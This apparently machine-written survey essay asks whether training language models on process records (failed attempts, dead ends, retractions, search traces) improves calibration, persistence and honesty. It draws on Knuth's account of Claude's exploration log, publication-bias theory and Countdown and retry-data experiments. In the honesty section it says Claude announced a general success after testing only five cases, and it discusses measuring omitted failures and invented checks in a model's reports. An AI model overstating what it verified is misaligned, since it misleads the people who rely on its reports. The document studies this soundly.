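# Training language models on failed attempts, dead ends and revised drafts

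## Process records, finished texts and the three outcomes compared

Large language models learn to write by predicting existing text, most of which is finished work. A finished artifact, such as a published proof, a released program or a journal article, is the final version without the path that led to it. A process record shows the work as it happened, including mistakes, abandoned approaches and intermediate versions. Examples include revision histories, laboratory notebooks, version control logs (the saved sequence of changes to a program) and AI agent logs, though few are complete. The question is whether a model trained on such records judges its own chances of success more accurately, continues more sensibly after a failure, and reports doubt and failure more honestly than a model trained on finished artifacts alone.

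### A proof and the log behind it

One mathematical result from early 2026 exists in both forms. *Claude's Cycles* (Knuth, 2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, solved half of a problem that had occupied Knuth, a computer scientist at Stanford, for several weeks. The problem concerns a grid of m × m × m points. Three one-way arrows leave each point, and each raises a different coordinate by one, going back to zero after m − 1. The task is to divide all the arrows among three round trips, each visiting every point exactly once, for every m above 2. Claude found a construction for odd m.

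The finished artifact is an 18-line C program and Knuth's proof that its rules work for every odd m. The process record is a log that Knuth's friend Filip Stappers, who gave Claude the problem, told it to update after every test program. The log covers 31 explorations in about an hour. Simple linear and quadratic formulas failed, and a brute-force search for m = 3 was too slow, with 6<sup>27</sup> assignments to try. Claude found a useful change of coordinates in exploration 15, and in exploration 20 it solved a single grid size using simulated annealing, a randomized search. After more annealing without progress, it concluded in the log that the method "cannot give a general construction". In exploration 27 it nearly succeeded, finding three cycles that each worked alone for every m from 3 to 9 but conflicted at a few points. It proved in exploration 29 that no repair along those lines could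 work. In exploration 30 it went back to the solution from exploration 20 and found a regularity in it, which became the program.

A reader of the program and proof learns a rule that works, but not that linear formulas fail, that the near miss could not be fixed, or that the answer came from what had looked like a dead end (a line of work abandoned because it did not lead to the goal). The finished version also leaves out any backtracking, which is giving up the current step or approach and returning to an earlier point to try another.

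The log is also incomplete. Claude sometimes stopped on random errors, the restarts lost some search results, and Stappers had to remind the model repeatedly to write down its progress. Other kinds of records have different gaps. In *The Paper Behind the Paper*, the head of a research group at UC Santa Barbara analyzed more than 7,600 edits to six of the group's papers and found that the median share of sentences surviving from one major version to the next was 0%. The edit history showed what changed but not why. In *ScholaWrite*, Le, Wang and colleagues (2025) recorded nearly 62,000 edits to five computer science preprints and tried to fill that gap by annotating the writers' intentions. Programmers choose which snapshots to save as commits, so commits may omit most dead ends.

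### From Medawar's question to invented drafts

People complained that finished texts hide the work behind them long before language models existed. In *Is the scientific paper a fraud?*, the biologist Peter Medawar (1964) answered yes. He first asked the question in a 1963 radio talk. The date on the printed text matches a second broadcast, which the BBC (1964) listed for 4 January.

Medawar argued that the form of scientific papers misrepresents the thinking behind them, not that their facts are false. The results section is written as if the author gathered data without expectations, although every experiment starts from an expectation that determines which observations matter. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he argued that scientists guess a hypothesis, deduce predictions from it, test them, and discard or modify the hypothesis if the predictions fail. On this account, discarded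 guesses are an ordinary product of research, but Medawar's main remedy, moving the discussion to the front of the paper, would restore only the guess that survived. Journals also favor positive results, so a model trained on published papers may learn to expect too much success.

In *State of GPT*, a talk at Microsoft's Build conference, Andrej Karpathy (2023) applied the point to language models. His example was a sentence stating that California has 53 times the population of Alaska. A writer has to look up two figures, divide one by the other and check that the result is plausible, but a model is trained only on the finished sentence. According to published notes on the talk, also titled *State of GPT* (2023), Karpathy thought the models of the time did not reflect, check their work or correct their mistakes along the way. That description fits reasoning models less well, since developers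 train them to write a long exploratory chain of thought before they answer. The kind of model an experiment starts from therefore matters a good deal.

Because genuine records are scarce, several groups have tried to invent the missing process. *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* (2025) treats web text as the compressed result of hidden thinking, and trains a model both to infer that thinking and to learn from it. In *Unfolding Scientific Papers into Multi-Turn Generation Trajectories for Continued Pre-Training*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) did something similar for 1.8 million whole papers, producing reconstructed trajectories. A trajectory is the ordered record of one attempt at a task, with its thoughts, actions and observed results. In a reconstructed trajectory, a model invents that record afterwards from a finished artifact. Here the model wrote a request, a plan and a deliberation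 before each section, and the pipeline copied the sections word for word.

The generator could see the finished section when it wrote the deliberation, so every deliberation leads to text that was kept. An invented process can even be free of mistakes. *Reviser* (2026) describes a model that writes by moving a cursor and inserting or deleting text. One of the synthetic writing orders in its training jumps backward often but inserts every token exactly once. Such data cannot teach a model what to do with a draft that was wrong.

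### Four uses of a failed attempt

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and learns to predict each token from the ones before it. For a text $y_1, \ldots, y_T$ that follows some context $x$, training lowers the loss

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t \,\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and $w_t$ is a weight, normally 1. Pretraining is the first round of this, on a very large corpus. Continued pretraining is further training of the same kind on new text. Fine-tuning comes later and uses a smaller set of chosen examples, often requests paired with good answers. Nothing in the formula separates truth from error. If the text contains a wrong step, training makes that step more probable in similar contexts, just as it would a right one.

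The simplest way to use a failed attempt is to train a model to imitate all of it, with every weight at 1. From Claude's log, a model would learn to propose a brute-force search, notice that it is too slow and move on, but it would also learn to start with the brute-force search. The same applies to retry data, which is training text where a wrong step is directly followed by a retraction and a correct step.

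In loss masking, the developer sets the loss weight to 0 on chosen tokens, such as wrong steps. The model still reads those steps, so it learns how to proceed after a mistake without learning to produce the mistake. Xu and colleagues used loss masking for another purpose. They masked the writing request and trained on the plan, the deliberations and the paper. Masking mistakes is harder because someone has to identify them first.

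A developer can also label each attempt "failed" or "solved". If the label comes before the attempt, the model learns two styles of work, and the user can later ask for the solved kind. The model must predict the label if it comes after the attempt, so it practices judging from the work whether the work will succeed, which is much closer to calibration.

Finally, the developer can train the model to make the failure less probable. Reversing the sign of the loss does this, but it pushes the probability down without limit and can damage the model's other predictions. Practical methods therefore usually raise the probability of a successful attempt relative to a failed one, or give the failure a low score in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scores on its own attempts.

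Labeling failures and training against them both depend on a correct account of what failed. Air Street Press' *AI needs science’s search history*, an essay in an investor's newsletter, applies this to laboratory work. An experiment may fail because the hypothesis was wrong, because a reagent had degraded or because the test was too weak to detect anything, and a model that learns only "failed" will learn noise. A laboratory that considers five experiments and runs one also has no outcome for the other four. The essay therefore recommends that each decision record list the evidence at the time, the candidate experiments, the expected result, confidence and cost of each, the choice and its reason, what happened next, and how the scientist's view changed. The record's timestamps must come before the outcome.

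Even in mathematics, where every check is exact, it can be hard to label an attempt correctly. In Claude's second exploration, a brute-force search for m = 3 failed. In the eighteenth, after the change of coordinates, an exhaustive search for the same m succeeded in a tenth of a second. Training against the first search risks teaching a model to avoid a method that only needed a better formulation of the problem.

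### Measuring calibration, persistence and honesty

Calibration is the match between a model's stated or implied confidence and the share of its answers that are correct. The usual summary is expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of answers with similar confidence. With $N$ answers in groups $b$ of size $n_b$,

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\,\mathrm{acc}(b) - \mathrm{conf}(b)\,\bigr|.$$

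The Brier score works on single answers. It is the mean squared distance between the confidence $p_i$ and the result $o_i$, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2.$$

Suppose a model gives ten answers at 90% confidence and gets six right. All ten fall into one group, with accuracy 0.6 and confidence 0.9, so the ECE is 0.30. Each right answer adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 to the Brier sum and each wrong one adds 0.9² = 0.81. The total is 0.06 + 3.24 = 3.30, and dividing by ten gives a Brier score of 0.33. Lower is better on both measures.

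If the model had stated 60% each time, its ECE would be zero and its Brier score 0.24. Those identical estimates would not separate the six right answers from the four wrong ones, and only the Brier score reflects that. A model that gave 100% to the six right answers and 0% to the four wrong ones would score zero on both.

Accuracy alone can also change these numbers. If the model learns more about the subject and gets nine of ten answers right, its ECE falls from 0.30 to zero even though its stated confidence is still 90%. A study that finds better calibration after training on process records therefore has to report accuracy as well. It also has to measure confidence the same way in both models, whether by token probabilities, a percentage stated in words or agreement among repeated answers.

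Persistence means continuing to make useful attempts after a failure while the budget allows it, whereas looping means repeating the same failed step. Counting attempts cannot distinguish the two, so better measures are the share of tasks a model solves after its first attempt fails, the number of distinct approaches it tries, and the share of its actions that repeat an earlier failure with no new information. When two models are compared, both should start from the same failed state. Otherwise the stronger model fails only on the harder tasks and looks worse at recovering.

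The even-m half of Knuth's problem shows that the line between repeating an approach and trying a new one can be blurred. Stappers asked Claude to continue to this half, and after a while the model could no longer write and run its test programs correctly. In a later session of about four hours, it kept working but spent the last part mostly on making its search faster instead of looking for a general construction, which was neither strict repetition nor a new approach. Things improved when Stappers suggested a different solver.

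Honesty about uncertainty means saying what one does not know, did not do or failed to do. It is judged against the evidence at hand, while accuracy is judged against the truth. Claude's program had passed for m = 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11 when the model announced its success. At that point, Claude could honestly have reported that the program worked for those five values, but not that it was proved for all odd m, even though Knuth's proof later showed the construction to be correct. A model can also be honest but inaccurate if it gives a wrong answer and truthfully says it has not checked it. To measure honesty, an evaluator compares the final report with the log and counts the failures it omits and the checks it invents. The evaluator must also count false admissions of failure, or a model that always claims to have failed would get a perfect score.

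### What a fair comparison needs

The two models should train on the same subject matter. If one trains on failed proofs and the other on news, any difference between them may come from the mathematics rather than the failures. The best control for a claim about dead ends is the same record with the dead ends cut out, since the plans and explanations in a full record could help by themselves.

The models should also train on the same number of tokens, which is awkward because process records are longer than finished texts. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, 30 billion tokens of papers became 57 to 60 billion tokens of trajectories. Under an equal budget, the model trained on plain papers has to repeat them or make up the difference with other text, and researchers should report which.

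The models being compared also need the same later training, because fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can change how a model expresses doubt and how long it keeps trying. These changes may hide an effect of the earlier data or be mistaken for one. Xu and colleagues kept later training the same, giving identical fine-tuning to a model trained on trajectories and a model trained on the same papers as plain text. But they measured writing, general reasoning and long-document reading. Better scores on these are weak evidence about calibration, persistence or honesty, which need to be measured separately.

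Air Street Press proposes a test with the opposite strengths. It would give one model only papers and another papers plus decision histories, then have both rank options for the next experiment in unfamiliar projects. It would score them on measures including calibration and how quickly they abandon weak branches. As described, though, the second model gets more text. Giving the first an equal quantity of additional papers from the same fields would remove that advantage.

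## Theoretical arguments for and against training on failed attempts

There are three reasons to expect a model trained on process records to do better in such a comparison. Published work overstates how often attempts succeed, rarely shows anyone recovering from a mistake, and leaves out the search that led to the result. These arguments rest on different premises and require different data, so evidence for one may not support the others.

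### Success rates in published work

Suppose that researchers in some field make 100 attempts, of which 30 succeed. Journals publish 27 of the successes and 3 of the 70 failures. Of the 30 published reports, 90% describe a success, although the true rate is 30%. A model fitted to this literature learns the 90% rate. If it gave that figure as its confidence for each of 100 new attempts of the same kind, its expected calibration error (ECE) would be 0.60 and its Brier score 0.57. A model that gave a confidence of 30% each time would have an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.21.

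The distortion comes from publishing successes and failures at different rates. If the true success rate is $s$, and journals publish a share $a$ of the successes and a share $b$ of the failures, the success rate in the literature is

$$\frac{sa}{sa + (1-s)b},$$

which equals $s$ only when $a = b$. In the example, $a$ is 0.9 and $b$ is about 0.04. The records therefore don't have to be complete. If journals published 63 of the 70 failures, the same 90% share as for successes, the literature would show 27 successes in 90 reports, which is the correct 30%.

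Real literatures can be about this lopsided. Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, cites a comparison of psychology papers in which 96% of 152 standard papers reported positive results, but only 44% of 71 Registered Reports did. Journals accept Registered Reports before anyone knows the results. Selection for positive results may not explain the whole difference, since researchers may choose riskier hypotheses for Registered Reports.

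*Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) defines a related measure, the null result gap, as the share of published hypotheses that the literature presents as successful minus the share that are true or replicate. Chauhan roughly estimates the gap for psychology at 56 percentage points (92% minus 36%). The gap measures false successes in print rather than missing failures, so it is zero in the example above, where all 27 published successes are real. Records of unpublished failures would correct a false published result only if they included failed attempts to replicate it.

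### Calibration to a corpus and to the world

Whether a biased literature produces a biased model depends on what pretraining rewards. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) defines a language model as calibrated if, on average, the pieces of information it generates with a given probability appear in naturally occurring text with that same frequency. Calibration is therefore measured against the text, which may not describe the world accurately.

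*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why pretraining pushes models toward this kind of calibration. If a model gives a group of statements more probability than their frequency in the corpus warrants, scaling that probability down lowers the loss. In the example, a model that gives probability $q$ to the word "succeeded" has an average loss of $-0.9\log q - 0.1\log(1-q)$, which is lowest at $q = 0.9$. At that value, the model is perfectly calibrated to its corpus but wrong about the world by 60 percentage points.

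Training only on true statements does not stop a model from making false ones. Kalai and Vempala prove that a calibrated model must make false statements about arbitrary facts, such as who ate what for lunch, at a rate close to the share of such facts that appear exactly once in the training data. Facts that appear only once are a sign that many others never appeared. A model that matches the training data has to produce new statements of this kind, and most of the plausible ones are false.

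In a footnote, they remark that a model is unlikely to stop midway and admit ignorance if its training data contain no such retractions. This seems to support training on process records, but Kalai and colleagues later extended the proof to training data that include some "I don't know" answers and still found a lower limit on errors. A model learns from such data how often writers admitted ignorance, which is different from learning where its own knowledge ends.

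More complete records would therefore fix the selection problem only if the recorded outcomes are correct, the new tasks resemble the recorded ones, and the records cover the same kind of attempt as the one being judged. A model judging its own proof, for example, needs the success rate of its own proofs, not that of human mathematicians. The model may also learn a separate rate for each kind of text, and still predict a 90% success rate whenever it is writing something that looks like a journal article.

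Finished texts can also state a failure rate outright. Lee cites a rate of over 90% for drug candidates that enter clinical trials, and a model could learn this from a review article without reading about any failed trial in detail. To test whether models expect too much success, Lee proposed asking them to predict the outcomes of 200 to 500 completed trials from what was known at the start, but did not run the test.

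Training after pretraining may matter more than what the pretraining corpus contains. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that is 30% sure does better by guessing. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a penalty for wrong answers in the question. If a wrong answer loses nine points, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90% sure. Without such a change, training for high test scores could undo any honesty about uncertainty that a model learned from its corpus.

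### Mistakes that the training data never show

The distribution-shift argument comes from imitation learning, in which a learner copies the actions of an expert. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, consider a learner that errs with probability $\epsilon$ in the situations that the expert encountered. After a mistake, the learner may be in a situation that the expert never reached, with no example to follow. In the worst case it gets every remaining step wrong. A first mistake at step $t$ of $T$ then costs $T - t + 1$ steps, and the expected number of mistakes is at most

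$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \epsilon\,(T-t+1) = \frac{\epsilon\,T(T+1)}{2}.$$

This grows with the square of the task's length. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and 100 steps, it comes to about 5 mistakes. If mistakes did not lead to further mistakes, the figure would be 0.1.

Their remedy is an algorithm called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The learner acts, the expert labels each situation the learner reached with the right action, and the learner trains again on all the data collected. The learner then falls short of the expert by about $uT\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is now the error rate in situations the learner itself reaches, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the shortfall if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When the expert can get back on track in a few steps, $u$ is small and the shortfall grows only in proportion to $T$. When a single mistake ruins the task, $u$ can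 be as large as $T$ and the guarantee is no better than before. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can avoid quadratic growth in the worst case, even if the learner can consult the expert.

A finished proof is like the expert's path in imitation learning. A model that has read only finished proofs and then writes a wrong line has to continue a kind of text it has rarely seen. Process records that include corrections would supply the missing examples, but the mistakes in them are other people's, such as a chemist's in an old laboratory notebook, while DAgger uses the learner's own. DAgger also trains the learner on the expert's action and never on its own wrong one, so it is closer to masking the loss on mistakes than to imitating a whole record. However, one controlled experiment found masking unnecessary.

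Researchers also dispute whether errors compound this way in language models. The quadratic bound comes from counting wrong steps, whereas language models are trained to minimize logarithmic loss. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proves that with this loss, plain imitation of an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation avoids quadratic growth. The proof assumes that the learner can represent the expert exactly and uses the same parameters at every step. Under those conditions, consulting the expert during training brings no general improvement. In the paper's experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the gap between the learner's performance and the expert's did not grow with the length of the task.

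Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, prove that when the learner cannot match the data exactly, next-token prediction can amplify the remaining error in proportion to the length of the text. Any method that adds up a loss for each token has this weakness, including methods that consult an expert. Language models probably cannot match human text exactly, because writers draw on experiments, conversations and scratch work that the model cannot see. Compounding error is therefore a reasonable concern for language models, but training on corrections is not guaranteed to fix it.

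There is some direct evidence that a model's mistakes lead it to make more. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of words with number values and had them keep a running sum as new words arrived. The more errors the researchers planted in a model's earlier answers, the lower its accuracy at turn 100, even though an answer counted as correct if it updated the previous sum correctly, whether or not that sum was right. Models with more than 200 billion parameters had the same weakness, but Alibaba's Qwen3 models did not when they reasoned before answering, even if every earlier answer was wrong.

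This fits the distribution-shift argument, but calibration to a corpus would have the same effect, since a text that already contains several errors probably has more to come. If that is the cause, training on records in which errors lead to corrections should weaken the effect, and training on records in which errors pile up should strengthen it. The Qwen3 result also suggests that models can learn to recover from errors without any human records. Qwen3's developers used reinforcement learning, although Sinha and colleagues note that removing earlier reasoning from the conversation may also have helped.

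### The search behind a solution

A model could have the right success rates and make few errors, and still not know how to find a solution. Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs*, argue that written solutions to hard problems do not show how anyone arrived at them. They describe the real process as

$$q \to z_1 \to \cdots \to z_K \to (s_1, \ldots, s_n, a),$$

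where $q$ is the question, $s_1$ to $s_n$ are the written steps and $a$ is the answer. The $z$ terms are the ideas, trials and checks that the written solution omits. Xiang and colleagues call this hidden part Meta Chain-of-Thought. In school algebra there is little of it, because the written steps are more or less how people solve the problem.

Xiang and colleagues illustrate a hard case with the "windmill" problem from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad. A line turns around one point of a finite set, no three of which lie on a line. Whenever it hits another point, that point becomes the new pivot, and the process continues forever. Contestants had to show that, for some starting line, every point serves as a pivot infinitely often. The solution takes a few sentences and begins with a line that splits the points roughly in half, but the reason for this choice becomes clear only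 later in the argument. They report that only a handful of the more than 600 contestants solved the problem, and that standard tools such as the convex hull, the outline around the points, did not help.

To predict the first sentence of the solution from the problem alone, a model has to do the whole search in its internal computation. If the text includes the search, predicting each step takes much less computation. The solution is widely available online, but almost nothing there explains how the usual approaches fail.

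*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) describes a small version of the same difficulty, in which a model has to write out a path through a graph to a given goal. During training, the model always sees the correct beginning of the path and can find most of the later points from it by simple lookup. The early choice that requires planning then gets too little training signal, as *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) explains. Training on the reversed path solved the problem.

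A reversed path contains no dead ends, so the argument doesn't establish that a model needs to train on failed attempts. A model may need to see how someone finds a solution, but a plan or a better order of steps might be enough. A model can also develop its own search through reinforcement learning. Xiang and colleagues recommend fine-tuning on written-out searches before reinforcement learning, so the searches may mainly provide a better starting point.

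### Copied errors, missing reasons and untried options

All three arguments face the objection that next-token prediction also teaches the model to make the mistakes. With a complete record of the 100 attempts, a model can correctly forecast a 30% success rate, but if it imitates those attempts with equal weight, about 70% of its own attempts will also fail. Developers need labels or masking so that the model can use the failures to make forecasts without imitating them when it acts.

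Published reports of failure often lack the information needed to label them. Air Street Press cites a review of 234 negative studies in five leading medical journals. Only 30% discussed statistical power (the chance of detecting an effect that exists), and half clearly defined their main outcome. Lee would sort failures into flawed methods, sound experiments with a negative result, and cases where nobody can tell which. Lee expects unsorted failures to be less useful and possibly harmful, but also cites a chemistry study in which training on failed reactions improved predictions.

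Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, give a theoretical reason to want labeled failures. They prove that a detector trained only on correct statements cannot, in general, learn to tell whether a model produces false ones, because it cannot distinguish a false statement from a correct one it has not yet seen. With examples labeled correct and incorrect, detection eventually becomes possible. This second result assumes accurate labels, so it does not apply to an unlabeled log. It also assumes unlimited data, so it does not establish how many failures a real model would need.

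Experiments that nobody ran have no recorded outcomes, which is a case of the selective labels problem. In an example from *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020), a lender finds out whether an applicant repays only if it makes the loan. Suppose a laboratory considers 100 ideas, tries 40 and succeeds with 12. Its log shows a 30% success rate, but the rate for all 100 ideas could be anything from 12% to 72%, depending on how many of the 60 untried ideas would have worked. A model trained on the log learns to predict whether an idea will work only for ideas that an expert chose, as *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out. This matters most for a model that proposes its own experiments, since no expert has filtered its ideas.

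Pooling records from different decision-makers can help because one may have approved a case that another rejected, an approach used in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023). *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) relies on two assumptions to get a single estimate instead of a range. Among cases with the same recorded information, the choice to try one must be unrelated to whether it would succeed, and every kind of case must have had some chance of a trial. Scientists who follow unrecorded hunches violate the first assumption, and pooling can't reveal what would have happened with ideas that everyone rejects. Air Street Press therefore suggests that laboratories sometimes run the experiment they ranked second, and that funders set aside a small part of a grant for it.

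Records also reflect local habits and constraints. In Air Street Press' example, a laboratory never uses cryo-EM, a method for imaging frozen molecules, because it doesn't own the microscope. A model trained on its records may learn that cryo-EM is rarely the right choice. Similarly, people often stop because a grant runs out or a deadline arrives, and a model that copies them may give up with most of its budget left. Recording the reasons for these decisions would help, but researchers may start writing records to impress the scorer once someone scores them.

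### What each argument predicts

The arguments lead to different expectations for the three outcomes:

| If this argument is right | Calibration | Persistence | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Forecasts of success move toward the true rate | Could rise or fall | More reports of failure, but at the rate found in the records |
| Distribution shift | Confidence falls after a mistake, with little change before one | Better recovery, especially on long tasks and from familiar kinds of mistakes | More admissions of error during the work, if the records state them openly |
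| Hidden process | Better on hard problems, if the model learns to check its ideas | More distinct approaches on hard problems, little change on easy ones | No clear gain in the final answer |

The selection argument doesn't show whether a model that expects failures will persist after one. The model might treat the failure as normal and carry on, or it might decide that another attempt isn't worth the effort.

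Training on the hidden process may not teach a model to be honest about its failures. Xiang and colleagues' formula puts the search first and the polished solution last, so a model trained on the whole sequence may learn to explore, fail and then write an answer that omits the failures, as human authors do. To learn to report them, it would need training records that end with a frank account of what did not work.

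Which data should be enough also depends on the argument. One-line reports of failed experiments could correct a model's estimate of the success rate, but would teach it nothing about recovery or search. Training on thousands of corrected algebra slips might improve recovery and leave the model as overconfident as before about whether a new drug will work.

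## Controlled experiments with artificial mistakes and search traces

Researchers who write the mistakes themselves, or generate them with a program, know exactly which steps are wrong. They can therefore produce the same record with and without its dead ends, a control that is rarely possible with real notebooks and logs. But the mistakes are artificial, the tasks are mostly puzzles or school mathematics, and the models are small.

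### Search traces in a number game

In the game of Countdown, a player combines a few given numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to reach a target. Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Stream of Search (SoS)*, used it to compare finished solutions with records of the search for them. One of their problems is to make 18 from 74, 24, 36 and 44. The finished solution has three steps: 74 + 24 = 98, 36 + 44 = 80 and 98 − 80 = 18. A search program's record for the same problem, shortened here and put into simpler notation, runs as follows:

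```
start: 74, 24, 36, 44        target: 18
   74 − 44 = 30    leaves 24, 36, 30    (A)
   44 − 36 = 8     leaves 74, 24, 8     (B)
   ... three more first steps           (C, D, E)
go to A
   36 − 24 = 12    leaves 30, 12        (A1)
   36 − 30 = 6     leaves 24, 6
   ... three more second steps
go to E, then B, C and D
   ... twenty more second steps
go back to A1
   30 − 12 = 18    target reached
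```

The program tried 31 operations and ended with a different three-step solution. The trace shows which branches it left, but not why.

Gandhi and colleagues prepared 500,000 problems, each with a search trace and a finished solution. They generated the traces with twelve imperfect search strategies, and only about 285,000 of the traces reached the target. They trained one 250-million-parameter model from scratch on the traces and another on the 500,000 finished solutions for the same number of steps. Although the search-trained model was trained on fewer correct solutions, it solved 51.27% of problems with new starting numbers, compared with 25.73% for the other model.

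This result fits the hidden-process argument, but the search-trained model had more chances to find the answer at test time. It could write up to 4,096 tokens and try dozens of branches, and its answer counted as correct if the right path appeared anywhere in the trace. The other model could give only one short path. Some of the gap may therefore come from making more attempts rather than choosing better ones.

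### The same comparison at equal cost

*To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues, 2025) removed this advantage. The researchers cut the failed branches out of the search traces and trained a direct-solution model on what was left, using only the 285,000 problems that the search had solved. At test time they let this model make as many independent attempts as it could with the compute used for one long search. The search-trained model wrote between 1,024 and 4,096 tokens.

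On Countdown, the direct-solution model did better at every budget in this range. On hard Sudoku boards, with about 20 of the 81 cells filled in, the search-trained model did better throughout, although its lead shrank as the budget grew. Qin and colleagues attribute the difference partly to depth, the number of steps in a solution. A Countdown problem with four numbers takes three steps, so starting again repeats little work, whereas a Sudoku solver that starts again loses dozens of correct entries.

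The test used only 200 problems per game, and it depends on a way to check answers. A direct-solution model succeeds if any of its attempts is right. This rule is fair for a puzzle but would be unfair for a medical diagnosis, where someone has to choose among the attempts without knowing the answer.

On Countdown, the search-trained model had mostly learned to copy the program that wrote its training data, and it made many mistakes on the problems where the program had made many. The direct-solution model solved most of the problems it could solve within ten attempts, while the program usually needed far more. Increasing the models' size from 3 million to 144 million parameters improved the direct-solution model but not the search-trained one, which stayed close to the 57% that the program had solved. On Sudoku, the program had solved nearly all the boards, so its records did not limit the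 search-trained model in this way, and both models improved with size.

The traces also made the model wordy. When Qin and colleagues left out one step of each search, so that the model had to work it out internally, the search-trained model roughly caught up with the direct one. Training on a mixture of 32 search strategies also helped, but less. Neither change removed all failures from the data, so the amount of detail in a record seems to matter separately from whether it includes dead ends.

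After reinforcement learning, the search-trained Countdown model solved nearly 70% of the test problems with the full 4,096 tokens, far more than the program it had learned from, and its search resembled the program's less closely. The direct-solution model got much better at its first attempt, solving just over 40% of problems that way, but its attempts became so similar that additional ones helped little. This matters more for persistence than the original comparison, because the model trained on dead ends kept finding new things to try, and a model that repeats itself gains little from a larger budget.

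Gandhi and colleagues had seen a smaller version of this effect. Further training on correct traces, or with reinforcement learning, raised their search-trained model's accuracy by five or six percentage points. The improved models also solved about 36% of a set of training problems that the original search had failed to solve, and about 4% of problems that none of the twelve strategies could solve.

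Finished solutions are still useful to a model that has learned to search. *Guided Stream of Search* (Moon, Park and Song, 2024) takes a failed trace, replaces one of its wrong branches with the next correct step, cuts off everything after that and lets the model continue. It repeats this until the trace reaches the target, then trains the model on the result. Accuracy rose by 13 points over the ordinary search-trained model, and by 20 with reinforcement learning added. Giving the model the correct steps at the start would be simpler, but the model assigns such traces low probability, and training on improbable text risks damaging what it has already learned. With failed branches in the trace, the correct step is more like something the model might have generated itself.

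TrialMaster, a system for proving statements in propositional logic, extends the use of search traces to failed proofs.

### Mistakes followed at once by a correction

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, studied single wrong steps that are immediately retracted, rather than the whole dead-end branches found in search traces. They used program-generated school math problems about quantities that depend on one another, such as the number of backpacks in each classroom. All arithmetic is modulo 23, which keeps the calculations easy so that errors come from the logic.

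The usual error on these problems is to begin calculating a quantity before the quantities it depends on are known. Ye and colleagues built their retry data from this error. Before each sentence of a correct solution, a program inserted, with probability $r$, the opening words of a sentence about a quantity that was not yet ready, followed by a special marker meaning "go back". It could then insert another in the same place. The average number of false starts before each correct step is therefore

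$$r + r^2 + r^3 + \cdots = \frac{r}{1-r},$$

which is 0.25 when $r$ is 0.2 and 1 when $r$ is 0.5. At the higher rate, the training text contains as many false starts as correct steps.

All the models trained from scratch on the same number of tokens. Since false starts use up tokens, a model given retry data trained on fewer problems than one given error-free solutions. The table gives accuracy on one of the hardest tests, problems that need 23 operations, for models trained on problems that need at most 15. The last column shows the effect of masking the loss on the false starts.

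| Probability of a false start | Accuracy, no masking | Accuracy, mistakes masked |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (error-free) | 78.3% | – |
| 0.05 | 78.8% | 82.3% |
| 0.1 | 81.7% | 84.0% |
| 0.2 | 88.3% | 90.9% |
| 0.4 | 90.2% | – |
| 0.5 | 94.5% | 93.2% |

Results improved as the mistake rate rose across this whole range. Masking added a few points at the lower rates on this test, but masked and unmasked models were within 0.2 points of each other on average across all the tests, so the experiment found masking unnecessary.

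The way the program chose mistakes explains why a model can read so many without learning to make them. Ye and colleagues give the example of a step with two correct continuations and eight wrong ones. At a mistake rate of 0.5, each correct continuation has a probability of 0.5/2 = 0.25 and each wrong one 0.5/8, or about 0.06, so a model that writes the most probable continuation will write a correct one. At a rate of 0.2, the models went back fewer than 0.3 times per solution on average, even on long problems. At 0.5 they went back two to four times, and masking reduced this. The models also added almost no unnecessary calculations on the standard tests.

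Human mistakes are not spread so evenly. If half of all students make the same mistake at a given step, and the rest split evenly between two correct continuations, the mistake has a probability of 0.5 in a record of their work and each correct continuation has only 0.25. A model trained on that record would then make the mistake first and correct it afterwards. Its final answer might still be right, but the reason masking was unnecessary for random errors doesn't apply to common ones.

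Ye and colleagues also tested mistakes that nobody had to design. They took a later step from the same solution, inserted its opening words too early and marked them for retraction. At a rate of 0.1, this raised average accuracy over all tests from 91.8% to 95.5%, about as much as carefully chosen mistakes did at that rate. At 0.5, accuracy fell to 74.6%, whereas with the carefully chosen mistakes, which were genuine errors, it reached 97.5%. Some of the inserted steps could correctly have come at that point, so the drop probably shows what happens when a record often retracts correct work, for example because a grant ran out.

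### Why light fine-tuning failed

Most developers do not train a model from scratch, so Ye and colleagues tried adding retry data afterwards. They started with a model trained only on error-free solutions and used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of adjustments on top of them. With false starts at a rate of 0.2, average accuracy ranged from 85.2% to 92.9%, depending on the size of the adjustments and on masking, compared with 91.8% for the original model. Masking did matter here. The smallest adjustments lowered accuracy by more than six points without masking and by little more than one point with it.

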